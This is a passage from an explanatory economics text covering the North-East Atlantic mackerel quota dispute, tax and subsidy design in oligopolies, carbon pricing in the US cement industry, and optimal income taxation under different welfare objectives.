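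WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* contrasts this cut with the 77% cut that ICES had advised, but the two percentages have different baselines. The four states' total was 48% below the catch advised for 2025, and ICES's was 70% below it. Compared with the actual catch in 2025, the cuts were 60% and 77%.

The parties outside the agreement were the bigger difficulty. The four shares add up to 79.45%, which left about 61,000 tonnes for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia then set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, according to the European Commission's statement in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The four parties and Russia had therefore claimed 102% of the total before the EU claimed any share. EU boats landed about 158,000 tonnes in 2024.

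| Party | Landings in 2024 (tonnes) | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 250,186 | 78,939 | −68% |
| UK | 225,562 | 91,348 | −60% |
| Iceland | 89,614 | 31,396 | −65% |
| Faroe Islands | 72,163 | 35,881 | −50% |
| Russia | 84,526 | 67,548 | −20% |

Russia cut its quota below its recent landings, but by much less than the four did. The Commission calculates that Russia's share of the total is now almost five times what it was in 2004.

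The agreement runs through 2028, and after that any party can leave with a year's notice. A government may let its fleet exceed its quota by up to 10% and must deduct the excess from the next year's quota. The four-party text sets no penalty for a larger excess.

The four states also asked ICES to test a long-term rule with the same proportional formula, and to simulate what would happen if catches were always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice. In June 2026 they and Greenland made a further request, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, for recovery rules that would always allow some fishing. They had reason to want such rules, because if the stock had been slightly smaller in 2025, even a zero catch might have failed the strict test of an even chance of recovery by 2027.

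### Why cutting alone does not pay

In December 2025, EU ministers accepted the 70% cut in mackerel catches that ICES had advised. Talks to persuade neighbouring countries to do the same failed, and in March 2026 the ministers raised the EU's quota to match its rivals', as Black Belt News Network reported.

Extending the lake example from two fishers to seven fleets, one for each coastal state and one for Russia, explains the reversal. A boat still earns 12 minus the number of boats on the water. Suppose some fleets form a pact and choose the number of boats that maximises their joint reward, while each of the others maximises its own.

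| Fleets in the pact | Reward of each member | Reward of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 16.00 |
| 7 | 5.14 | – |

When four fleets cut back, the other three send more boats, because each boat now earns more. The members are worse off than they would be without a pact, while the outsiders more than double their reward. Members gain only when at least six of the seven fleets have joined.

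An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving. The full pact of seven fails this test if the other six would keep cooperating after one fleet left, because that fleet would earn 16 instead of 5.14. The threat to go back to competing permanently can hold the pact together only if each fleet values next year's reward at more than about 70% of this year's, because a fleet that breaks its promise earns 11.76 for one year and 2.25 a year from then on. Carrying out this threat would also hurt the fleets that kept their promises, so a government may doubt that its neighbours would do it.

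Real fleets differ in size, and the four that signed in December 2025 landed 71% of the 2024 catch, so their pact is closer to a complete one than a pact among four of seven equal fleets. The toy lake also leaves out later years. ICES's forecasts imply that each tonne not caught in 2026 adds between 0.84 and 0.90 tonnes to the spawning stock in 2027. Any further gain must come from the young those fish produce, which all the fleets share. If Iceland takes 10.5% of every future catch, it gains from leaving a tonne in the sea only if that tonne eventually adds more than 9.5 tonnes to everyone's catches. The threshold is 3.3 tonnes for the UK and one tonne for all the parties together, before any discounting of future catches.

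### Ports, trade and supermarkets

With no single regulator, some parties have tried to change each other's rewards themselves. One forum for this is the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in international waters. Its members are the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. In November 2025 most members rejected the EU's call for catch limits in line with the science. In June 2026 every member except Russia adopted an EU proposal that applied only to Russia.

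The measures cap Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, which is 0.5% of the four states' total for 2026. Other members' vessels may not refuel a Russian vessel that exceeds the limit or take fish from it. The EU, the UK and Iceland apply the same restrictions in their own waters and close their ports to Russian vessels with more mackerel than the limit allows. The measures took effect on 28 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

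Because Russia objected to the cap, it works more like a tax than a quota, making fishing more expensive for boats that depend on foreign ports and fuel. It covers the waters where Russia used to take about 90% of its catch. But the Commission calls the measures insufficient. Russian vessels transfer fish at sea in the area more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring, and the EU wants to ban such transfers. Russia also took only 9% of the 2024 catch, and the measures don't limit the other fleets.

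A trade measure can target a single country. The EU's sanctions against Russia, for example, now include limits on imports of some fish products and a complete ban on Russian cod.

Pressure from shops is much less precise. Mackerel from the region has lost its sustainability certification because of overfishing and the poor state of the stock, according to World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting*. The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which retailers back, has urged the coastal states to agree on quotas, according to WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years*. European supermarkets repeated the warning in October 2026 (Sturgeon 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*). A label that depends on the state of the whole stock gives the fleets a joint reason to cooperate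 but no reason to cut alone, because a country that halved its catch would still have to sell uncertified fish until the others had done the same.

### The advice for 2027

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a catch of no more than 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported a 102% increase, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported an 11% cut. Both are correct, because the increase is relative to the 174,357 tonnes that ICES advised for 2026 and the cut is relative to the roughly 400,000 tonnes that boats will probably catch that year.

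Norway's Institute of Marine Research puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above $B_{\lim}$ (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). That is still about a fifth below the precautionary level of 4.12 million tonnes that ICES set in 2025, so Jonassen is wrong to explain the increase by saying that the stock is now above the "precautionary limit". Sørensen (2026), in *Biologer anbefaler et væsentligt større makrelfiskeri i 2027*, correctly reports that the stock has passed a "critical" limit.

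The stock estimate rose by only 17%, which AFP attributes to a slightly larger biomass than expected and twice as many fish over the age of two. Most of the rise in the advice, about 70%, came from crossing the limit, because ICES no longer had to apply its strict test. This estimate is based on the 299,010 tonnes that the proportional formula had given for 2026, which is the figure the 2027 advice exceeds by 18%.

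The advice could fall again just as abruptly. The stock estimate is only about 4% above the limit, well within its margin of error, and the Norwegian institute estimates a 33% risk that the stock will be below the limit in 2028 even if every government follows the advice. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Går ut med foreløpig toktrapport fra makrelltoktet* (2026) reports that the summer survey found more young mackerel but still few older ones.

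Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish group of mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates" the total that the coastal states chose for 2026 (Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). But ICES's earlier forecasts suggest that the 2026 quota made little difference to the estimate. Repeating the 2025 catch instead of following the advice would have made the 2026 spawning stock only about 107,000 tonnes smaller, because ICES measures it at spawning time, partway through the year. The new estimate is nearly 500,000 tonnes above the forecast, so the quota can explain only a small part of the gap. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, credits both the large cut in catches and the arrival of a reasonable number of two-year-old fish.

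The four states' shares still apply in 2027. If the states adopt ICES's figure as their total, about 72,500 tonnes will remain for the EU, Greenland and Russia. If Russia then sets a quota of 67,548 tonnes again, the EU and Greenland will have about 5,000 tonnes between them.

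## Taxes and subsidies in an oligopoly

When a firm in an oligopoly sells more, the price falls, which hurts its rivals and helps its customers. The right tax therefore depends on whether the designer counts the customers' welfare as well as the firms'. In a fishery, by contrast, a boat that catches more fish hurts the other boats but hardly affects buyers if the price depends on a world market.

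### The fishery game with customers

In the standard model of an oligopoly, which Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to produce and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. Suppose four firms make the same product. When they make $Q$ units in total, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by $8 - Q/4$, so a firm that makes $q_i$ units earns

$$\pi_i = q_i\left(8 - \frac{Q}{4}\right).$$

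This has the same form as the reward of the four licensed fishing firms, with output in place of effort, so the same numbers apply. Without a tax, the firms make 25.6 units and earn 40.96 between them.

The corrective tax of 3 per unit cuts output to 16 and leaves the firms with a total profit of 16. If the designer refunds the revenue in fixed shares, they earn 64, the same as a cartel, and the government enforces the cartel's output for them.

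Buyers lose from this. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is $Q^2/8$ here. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits and the designer's revenue, minus any subsidies. It rises with output until the price equals the cost, at 32 units. The firms stop short of that because each extra unit a firm sells lowers the price of the units it already sells. When each firm sells 8 units, that loss is 2 per extra unit, so a subsidy of 2 per unit makes 32 units the equilibrium.

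| Policy | Output | Consumer surplus | Firms' profit | Designer's revenue | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 3 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 96 |
| Tax of 1.33 | 21.3 | 56.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 113.8 |
| None | 25.6 | 81.92 | 40.96 | 0 | 122.88 |
| Subsidy of 2 | 32 | 128 | 64 | −64 | 128 |

A designer who cares only about buyers and gives them the revenue chooses the tax of 1.33. The price rises by only four fifths of the tax, because the firms absorb the rest. Including the revenue, buyers get 85.3, slightly more than the 81.92 they get with no policy, at the firms' expense.

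A subsidy has the opposite problem. If buyers fund it through their taxes, their surplus of 128 shrinks to 64, and they would rather have no policy. The designer can fix this by charging the firms a fixed licence fee. Any total fee between 17.92 and 23.04 leaves both buyers and firms better off than without a policy.

So the best policy in the same game can be a tax of 3, a tax of 1.33 or a subsidy of 2, depending on whose welfare the designer counts. In Mguni and colleagues' general form, the designer's payoff is a function of the players' rewards. The players in Cournot's game are the firms, and the buyers appear only as a demand curve. A designer who applied the general form literally would choose the tax of 3 and reduce total surplus by 27 units. To avoid this, the designer has to add the buyers to the list of agents, even though they make no strategic choice.

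### What an oligopoly maximises

A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. Slade asked whether an oligopoly maximises anything. In this example it does, and the potential function is

$$\Phi = 8Q - \frac{1}{4}\Big(\sum_i q_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} q_i q_j\Big).$$

If $W = 8Q - Q^2/8$ is total surplus, some rearranging gives

$$\Phi = W - \frac{1}{8}\sum_i q_i^2.$$

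With a single firm, $\Phi$ is the monopolist's profit. With many tiny firms, the squares sum to almost zero, so $\Phi$ is almost equal to total surplus. Four firms fall between these cases. Their equilibrium maximises $\Phi$ at 102.4, where total surplus is 122.88, below its maximum of 128.

The formula also suggests a better subsidy. If the designer pays each firm $q_i^2/8$, the last term disappears and the firms jointly maximise total surplus while each pursues its own profit. If each firm makes 8 units, the payments total 32, half the cost of the flat subsidy, because a firm receives the full 2 only on its last unit. The designer doesn't need to know the firms' costs, and the rule still works if those costs differ.

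In *Mechanism Design for Efficient Nash Equilibrium in Oligopolistic Markets*, Lin, Wang and You (2021) propose a payment of this form for markets such as electricity, where suppliers bid to meet a fixed demand. Each firm bids the quantity it will supply per unit of price. The market pays the firm the square of its output, divided by twice the sum of its rivals' bids. If the rivals respond strongly to the price, the firm has little power over the price and receives a small payment. The market also charges each firm an amount that doesn't depend on its own bid.

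Lin and colleagues prove that the equilibrium has the lowest possible production cost if at least two firms would be active in the cheapest arrangement. At some level of the charge, taxes exactly cover subsidies. Computing this level requires the efficient outputs, which depend on the firms' private costs, and Lin and colleagues leave open how the market could obtain this information.

### Pass-through with many products

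Most firms don't sell identical goods. A tax on one product shifts the demand for others, and their sellers change their prices too. *Taxes and Market Power* (Galeotti, Golub and colleagues, 2021) studies a market in which each firm sets the price of one product. Some products are substitutes, such as two phones, and some are complements, such as a phone and its earbuds.

They analyse the effect of a tax using its pass-through, the share of the tax that reaches the price buyers pay. In the Cournot example it was four fifths. A monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on half.

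The example has three products: a video game, a word processor and a computer. The two programs don't affect each other's sales, but each is a complement to the computer. Units are chosen so that raising a product's price by 1 cuts its own sales by 1. Raising the computer's price by 1 then cuts each program's sales by about 0.71, and raising either program's price by 1 cuts the computer's sales by the same amount. Each firm's best price makes its profit per unit equal to the number of units it sells, so a firm that loses sales cuts its profit per unit by the same amount.

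Suppose the designer puts a tax of 1 on each computer. The computer's price rises by 0.67. The sellers of the two programs lose customers and each cut their price by 0.24. If computer sales are less than about 35% of the two programs' combined sales, buyers gain from the tax even if they receive none of the revenue.

Tracing such effects one by one through thousands of products would be hard, so Galeotti and colleagues look for bundles of products whose prices respond independently, so that a tax on one bundle changes only that bundle's price. They put the demand effects into a matrix $D$, in which $D_{ij}$ is the change in sales of product $i$ when the price of product $j$ rises by 1. The bundles are the eigenvectors of $D$. If prices change in the proportions of an eigenvector, sales change in the same proportions, multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue.

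| Change in tax on (game, word processor, computer) | Eigenvalue | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0) | −1 | 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | −2 | 1/3 |

A minus sign means a subsidy. The taxes in the top row make the programs more expensive and the computer cheaper, and the two effects on sales cancel. Since no firm loses sales, no firm cuts its profit per unit, and prices change by the full amount of the tax. When all three products become more expensive, each price rise also reduces the sales of the complements, and the firms absorb two thirds of the tax to limit the loss. In general, if the eigenvalue is $\sigma$ and a bundle's price rises by $r$, its sales and its profit per unit both fall by $|\sigma| r$. The tax equals the rise in price plus the fall in profit per unit, so the pass-through is $1/(1+|\sigma|)$.

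This gives a simple rule for a designer who wants to help buyers on a balanced budget. Raising a dollar by taxing the bundle with a pass-through of 1/3 costs buyers 33 cents. Spending that dollar on the bundle with a pass-through of 1 saves them a full dollar, so they gain 67 cents. If people buy two copies of each program for every computer, this policy taxes the computer by 81 cents and subsidises each program by 20 cents. The computer's price goes up by about 63 cents and each program's price goes down by about 32.5 cents. (These figures treat the change as small. A large one would also change how much people buy.)

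The rule achieves nothing if the products are independent, because every bundle then has a pass-through of 1/2. Galeotti and colleagues show that the possible gain grows with the squares of the effects between products, so whether the products are substitutes or complements doesn't matter. In a numerical example with linear demand, the best policy moves 6.3 from one bundle to another and raises consumer surplus from 9.5 to 10.8.

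Firms pay heavily for this gain. In the same example, their profits fall from about 22 to about 15. The reason is a relation that Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Market Interventions*, prove for small taxes and subsidies when each product's sales respond to its own price along a straight line:

$$\text{gain to buyers} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain to firms}) = \text{net subsidy}.$$

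With a balanced budget, the right-hand side is zero, so firms lose two dollars for every dollar buyers gain. The policy that is best for buyers therefore reduces total surplus.

### Subsidies when the designer barely knows demand

A designer who wants the largest total surplus should instead subsidise the bundles with low pass-through. For each dollar spent on a bundle, buyers gain $1/(1+|\sigma|)$ and firms gain $2|\sigma|/(1+|\sigma|)$. A dollar spent on a single product gives buyers 50 cents and the firm a dollar, while a dollar spent on the bundle of all three products in the example gives buyers 33 cents and firms \$1.33. When the eigenvalue is very large, buyers gain almost nothing and firms gain almost two dollars. If buyers must not lose, the combined gain of buyers and firms cannot exceed two dollars per dollar spent under any subsidy.

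To use this rule, the designer must know the bundles. In a market with a thousand products, there are a million possible effects of one product's price on another's sales, and most of them can only be estimated poorly. A subsidy based on wrong estimates could reduce total surplus. In *Robust Market Interventions* (latest version June 2026), Galeotti and colleagues ask when a designer with a noisy estimate of every effect can be confident of doing good. They have in mind a government or the operator of a large online marketplace such as Amazon.

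Their condition is called significant structure. The demand matrix must have some eigenvalues that are large compared with the noise in the estimates, and a substantial part of current sales must belong to the bundles that correspond to those eigenvalues. The designer's errors about quantities must also be no larger in scale than the quantities themselves.

Galeotti and colleagues illustrate the condition using a market with many product categories, such as tennis rackets and tennis shoes. Products are substitutes within a category and complements across categories. As the number of categories grows, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of products $n$, but the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With enough categories, the designer can identify the main bundle reliably, even though each individual effect remains uncertain. The proof uses a 1970 theorem by Chandler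 Davis and William Kahan, which limits how far noise can turn a matrix's eigenvectors when their eigenvalues are well separated from the others.

The main theorem is about small subsidies in markets with significant structure. If there are enough products, the designer can choose subsidies that, with high probability, yield gains of almost two dollars per dollar spent. Consumer surplus stays almost unchanged, both in total and for each household.

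Buyers gain almost nothing directly because prices hardly move. A tiny price cut across many complementary products raises the sales of all of them, since each purchase makes the others more attractive. The firms keep nearly the whole subsidy and earn about as much again on the extra sales. Helping buyers directly would mean subsidising bundles with high pass-through, but those have small eigenvalues, which the noise can hide. Galeotti and colleagues prove that in some markets with significant structure, no rule can guarantee buyers any fixed share of the spending. To share the gains, the designer has to charge firms in a way that doesn't change their prices, such as a fixed entry fee, and pass the money on to buyers.

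They tested the idea on simulated data with 256 products divided between two rival families, such as two game consoles with their controllers and games. The designer knew there were two families but not which products belonged to each. When the family pattern was weak relative to the noise, the subsidies were essentially random. The typical net gain was close to zero, and some subsidies reduced total surplus. When the pattern was strong, each dollar of subsidy raised total surplus by nearly a dollar, net of its cost.

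It is less clear that real markets have significant structure. Galeotti and colleagues point out that a model economists use to measure market power across the American economy treats all products as substitutes. Such a model can't have significant structure, and they found only small leading eigenvalues when they checked it with its original data. They argue that a model with complements would be more realistic, but they haven't estimated one yet. They also propose that a designer check the condition before spending much, by designing the subsidies with one set of demand estimates and predicting their effect with an independent set. If the predicted net gain is well below a dollar per dollar spent, the designer shouldn't trust the bundles.

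### Regulators without subsidies or cost data

These policies assume that the designer may pay subsidies, which is often not allowed. France once paid the main ferry operator to Corsica to run a fuller schedule, and the operator later had to repay €220 million because the European Commission judged the payment illegal state aid. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2026) mentions this case as a reason to study regulators who can only tax.

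In the four-firm example, a price cap could replace the subsidy. If the firms may charge only slightly more than their cost, a firm can't raise the price by holding back output, and together they make almost 32 units. But the regulator has to know the cost to set the cap, and the firms have reason to exaggerate it.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out what a regulator should do when a monopolist knows its own cost and the regulator doesn't. The regulator maximises consumer surplus plus $\alpha$ times the firm's profit, and sets the price and the subsidy according to the cost that the firm reports. As Wei and Zou restate the problem, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the cost per unit $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best price is

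$$p = c + (1-\alpha)\,c.$$

The last term arises because the firm can lie about its cost. If the regulator lets a firm with a cost of 0.4 make one more unit, a firm with a cost of 0.3 could claim a cost of 0.4 and earn an extra 0.1 on that unit. The regulator has to pay the low-cost firm at least that much to report honestly. When $\alpha = 1$, the payment is only a transfer, and the best price equals the cost. When $\alpha = 0$, the regulator gives the firm's profit no weight and sets the price at twice the cost, which lowers sales but also lowers the payment to the firm. Private information reduces total surplus here only because the regulator values buyers above the firm.

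Wei and Zou keep this set-up but remove the subsidy. In many cases the best policy is then a progressive price cap, under which the firm pays no tax up to a benchmark price and an increasing tax above it. In one of their examples, demand is $1 - p$ and the tax is half the amount by which the firm's price exceeds 0.5. A firm with a cost of 0.3 would charge 0.65 without the tax. With it, the firm lowers its price enough that buyers pay only 0.60 including tax, and sales rise from 0.35 to 0.40. For a firm with a cost of 0.6, however, the tax raises the buyers' price from 0.80 to 0.825 and reduces sales. The regulator can't tell the two firms apart in advance, so the policy is worth having only if low costs are common enough. Wei and Zou find that doing nothing is more likely to be best when high costs are common, when demand responds little to price, or when the regulator gives nearly equal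 weight to profit and consumer surplus.

Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, assume that the regulator can neither tax nor subsidise the firm, and give conditions under which a simple price cap is best.

### A carbon price for cement makers

Market power also changes the right tax on pollution. Suppose each unit the four firms make does 1 of damage to people outside the market. The best output falls from 32 to 28, but the firms make only 25.6 even without a tax. The usual corrective tax of 1 per unit cuts output to 22.4 and lowers total surplus, net of the damage, from 97.3 to 94.1. The best policy is still a subsidy, of 0.75 per unit. If the damage is $d$ per unit, the best tax is $1.25d - 2$ per unit, which is positive only when $d$ is above 1.6. A tax equal to the damage is better than no tax only when $d$ is above about 2.7.

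James Buchanan made this argument in 1969 and concluded that taxes equal to the full damage suit only competitive industries. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the benefits of less pollution would probably be much larger than the losses from market power. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan tested both views on the American cement industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2016).

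Cement is a good example of Buchanan's case. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan report in a 2013 draft that the five largest companies own 54% of US capacity to make clinker, the main ingredient. Because cement is heavy and cheap, most of it travels less than 110 miles, so each region has only a few sellers. Making a ton of cement releases nearly a ton of carbon dioxide, and a carbon price of \$20 a ton would raise a typical plant's operating costs by about half. Imports supply over a fifth of the market and arrive mainly by sea, so a tax on American plants can shift production, and the pollution, abroad.

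The model extends the Cournot game. Firms decide each year whether to enter, leave or change the size of their plants, and then how much to produce within that capacity. Fowlie and colleagues estimated the costs of these choices from 25 years of data and simulated the industry for 30 years under different carbon policies.

If the carbon price equals the damage from a ton of carbon, every policy in the study reduces welfare when that damage is below \$40 a ton. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the study, reports a loss of \$18 billion when the damage is \$30 a ton and firms must buy all their permits at auction, which works like a carbon tax. Firms shrink or close plants, the remaining firms gain more power over the price, and imports replace part of the lost output.

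The kind of refund that weakened the tax on the lake can reduce these losses. If the government hands out free permits in proportion to a firm's current output, it refunds part of the firm's carbon payments for each extra ton of cement. This works as a subsidy on output, which the industry needs because it produces too little. The policy improves welfare when the damage is above \$40 a ton. Free permits based on past production do worse, because they give a firm a reason to stay open but no reason to produce more. They still cause substantial losses when the damage is below \$60 a ton.

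The alternative is to tax carbon at less than the damage it causes. If a ton causes \$45 of damage, the best tax is \$15 in inland regions and \$5 on the coast, where domestic firms compete with imports. If the government also taxes imports according to their carbon content, the best coastal tax rises to \$25, which is higher than the inland tax because coastal markets are more competitive.

Much of the loss comes from plant closures, which a model with fixed plants leaves out. In the 2013 draft, whose estimates differ from the published ones, a carbon price of \$21 has only small effects on welfare if plants can't change size, but costs more than a billion dollars if they can.

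The model doesn't let plants switch to cleaner fuels, so it overstates the cost of a carbon price. It also assumes that foreign producers make extra cement to supply the additional imports. If they instead redirected cement they would have sold elsewhere, less pollution would move abroad than the model predicts. The estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price is uncertain, and other studies of cement have found much weaker responses.

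The results also depend on whose gains the designer counts. Fowlie and colleagues include the damage from foreign emissions, because carbon does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. They leave out the extra profits that foreign producers earn when American plants cut back, because an American regulator doesn't answer to those producers. A designer who counted those profits would find a smaller loss from the same tax.

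## An income tax chosen for the worst-off

An income tax discourages work much as a toll discourages driving, but extra work seldom harms anyone else, so the tax usually has no externality to correct. The designer taxes earnings to move money from high earners to low earners, and people work less as a result. A designer who wants the best outcome for the worst-off accepts a much larger drop in work than one who maximises the sum of everybody's rewards.

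### Why the tax falls on earnings

A designer who knew how much each person was able to earn could avoid the loss by charging talented people a fixed sum, however much they worked. Nobody would then have a reason to earn less. Governments tax earnings instead because ability is hard to observe.

In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971), everyone has the same tastes, but some people produce more per hour than others. The tax can depend only on earnings, so a skilled person can work fewer hours, earn the same as an unskilled one and pay the same tax, much as Baron and Myerson's monopolist could pass off a low cost as a high one.

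Mirrlees's designer maximises the sum of utilities, and each extra unit of consumption adds less to utility than the one before. In one of his numerical cases, a designer who could tax ability would give everyone a consumption of 0.19. A designer limited to an income tax gives only 0.03 to a person who doesn't work, and takes between 16% and 26% of an extra unit of earnings. Mirrlees had expected the analysis to support high taxes, but he concluded that an income tax is a much weaker tool against inequality than people had thought. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* argues that his assumptions about labour supply probably made his rates too low. When Mirrlees assumed far more unequal abilities, the rates rose to between about 50% and 60%.

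In the same year the philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. He asked what rules people would agree on if nobody knew their own talents or social position, and argued that they would allow inequalities only if they helped the worst-off. Economists read this "difference principle" as a maxmin objective, and in 1973 Anthony Atkinson and Edmund Phelps applied it to income tax.

*Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2026) shows that Rawls himself favoured a flat tax on spending, combined with progressive taxes on inheritances and gifts, and thought that a just society might need no progressive income tax. He also compared people by what he called primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than by utility. Even so, he welcomed the economists' work and told Phelps that such exercises test whether the principle is reasonable.

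Mirrlees and Rawls disagreed about taxing ability. Mirrlees suggested taxing hours worked as well as earnings, because the two together show what an hour of someone's work is worth. Rawls rejected any tax on talent because, he wrote, people would hide their talents and the tax could force gifted people out of worthwhile but badly paid jobs. Robert Nozick asked what idea of liberty could forbid a tax on talent but allow other taxes. Desmarais-Tremblay thinks Rawls never gave a satisfactory answer, since an income tax also influences which jobs people take.

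### A flat tax with an equal grant

Suppose everyone pays a share $\tau$ of their earnings and receives the same grant $R$. If average earnings are $Z$ and the government has no other expenses, then $R = \tau Z$. Let $e$ be the elasticity of earnings, the percentage by which $Z$ rises when the share people keep, $1 - \tau$, rises by 1%.

A small increase $d\tau$ in the tax rate would collect $Z\,d\tau$ per person if nobody reacted. But earnings fall by $eZ\,d\tau/(1-\tau)$, and the government loses a share $\tau$ of that. The grant therefore changes by

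$$dR = Z\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e\right)d\tau.$$

If the worst-off person earns nothing, they live on the grant. The maxmin designer raises the tax until the grant stops growing, at

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

This rate is 80% if $e = 0.25$ and 67% if $e = 0.5$. It is also the rate that maximises revenue, at the top of the Laffer curve. In the lecture notes *Econ 133*, Zucman calls it an upper bound for every objective, because above it a tax cut could make everyone better off.

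Other designers also care about the people who pay. Let $g_i$ be the value that the designer places on an extra dollar for person $i$, with the weights scaled so that their average is 1. The tax increase takes $z_i\,d\tau$ from a person who earns $z_i$. People also change how much they earn, but for a small tax change this hardly affects their own rewards, because each of them had already chosen the earnings that suited them best. The designer therefore gains

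$$Z\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e - g\right)d\tau, \qquad g = \frac{\text{average of } g_i z_i}{Z}.$$

Here $g$ is the average weight on a dollar of earnings. Setting the gain to zero gives

$$\tau = \frac{1-g}{1-g+e}.$$

With $g = 0.6$ and $e = 0.25$, the rate is 62%. The maxmin designer puts all the weight on someone with no earnings, so $g = 0$.

A designer who adds up rewards in money has $g = 1$ and sets no tax, because transfers cancel out in that sum and a tax would stop some work that is worth more than the effort it takes. A designer who added up incomes and ignored effort would subsidise work without limit and fund the subsidy with an equal charge on everybody.

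### Four people and four tax rates

Suppose that four people would earn 0, 20, 60 and 120 thousand dollars without a tax, and that each worker's elasticity is 0.25. A person's reward is what they can spend minus the cost of their effort. Without a tax, that cost is a fifth of their earnings.

| Designer's aim | Tax rate | Rewards of the four people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 0, 16, 48, 96 | 160 |
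| Largest sum with nobody below 20 | 47% | 20.0, 27.3, 41.8, 63.6 | 152.6 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 55% | 22.4, 28.4, 40.3, 58.1 | 149.2 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | 80% | 26.7, 28.9, 33.2, 39.6 | 128.4 |

Adding the logarithms of rewards is a form of priority weighting, which gives more weight to gains for people who have less. An extra dollar counts twice as much for a person with half the reward. If the designer instead minimises the sum of the reciprocals of the rewards, which favours the worse-off more strongly, the tax rate is 64%. Even steeper weights bring the rate closer to 80% but never above it.

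### How strongly earnings respond

All these rates depend on $e$, and economists disagree about its size. Neisser (2018), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, collected 1,448 estimates from 51 studies. The estimates varied with statistical method, sample, country and period, and Neisser found that selective reporting was common. A summary of the study on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy recommends giving a range of estimates instead of a single number.

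The Norwegian study *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* (Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) compares people whose marginal tax rates fell in a 2006 reform with people whose rates did not. To remove differences in earnings growth unrelated to tax, it subtracts the gap between similar groups in years without a reform. It estimates an average elasticity of about 0.21, with values below 0.1 at the median income and 0.35 at the 90th percentile.

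Putting an average elasticity of 0.21 into the formula gives a maxmin rate of 83%, which is too high if the best-paid respond most to tax. The formula uses the elasticity of total earnings, which weights each person's elasticity by their earnings. If the three workers in the example had elasticities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35, the plain average would be 0.18 but the elasticity of total earnings would be 0.25.

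A higher tax discourages work because people keep less of each extra dollar, but it also encourages work because it makes them poorer. Graber and colleagues estimated the second effect from how lottery winners responded to their windfalls. With both effects included, the elasticity is about zero at the median and 0.3 at the 90th percentile. A maxmin designer needs these estimates because near the top of the Laffer curve a higher tax brings no larger grant to offset what workers lose. Graber and colleagues still conclude that a lower top rate in Norway would raise significantly more revenue. If they are right, a maxmin designer would lower that rate.

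Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart (2025), in *Is the Elasticity of Taxable Income Mostly an Income Effect*, studied changes to top tax rates in four large Canadian provinces between 2013 and 2016. When they ignored the increase in each person's total tax bill, they estimated an elasticity of 0.10 for incomes below \$200,000 and 0.98 above. When they accounted for it, the estimates were 0.17 and 0.59. People with very high incomes face the largest increases in their tax bills, so they may be more likely to notice them or look for ways to avoid them. *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Dufour, Michaud and Smart, 2026), a later version of the paper, attributes the stronger response at the top to this rather than to greater sensitivity to tax rates. The 2025 estimates only partly support this explanation, since 0.59 is still more than three times 0.17.

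In *Behavioural Effects of a Top Marginal Income Tax Rate Increase*, Varjonen-Ollus found an elasticity of about 0.5 among wage earners in Finland's highest-paid 1%. In *Taxing the Unresponsive*, Bingley and Lanot (2026) estimated an elasticity of only about 0.01 for Danish employees between 1980 and 2022, based on how many people reported incomes close to the points where the tax rate jumps. That would imply a maxmin rate of 99%, but they attribute the result to institutional limits on how far employees can adjust the income they report, so it is weak evidence of what a 99% tax would do. Their estimates for the self-employed ranged from 0.05 to 0.45 and were higher when the tax rules gave people more opportunity to shift income.

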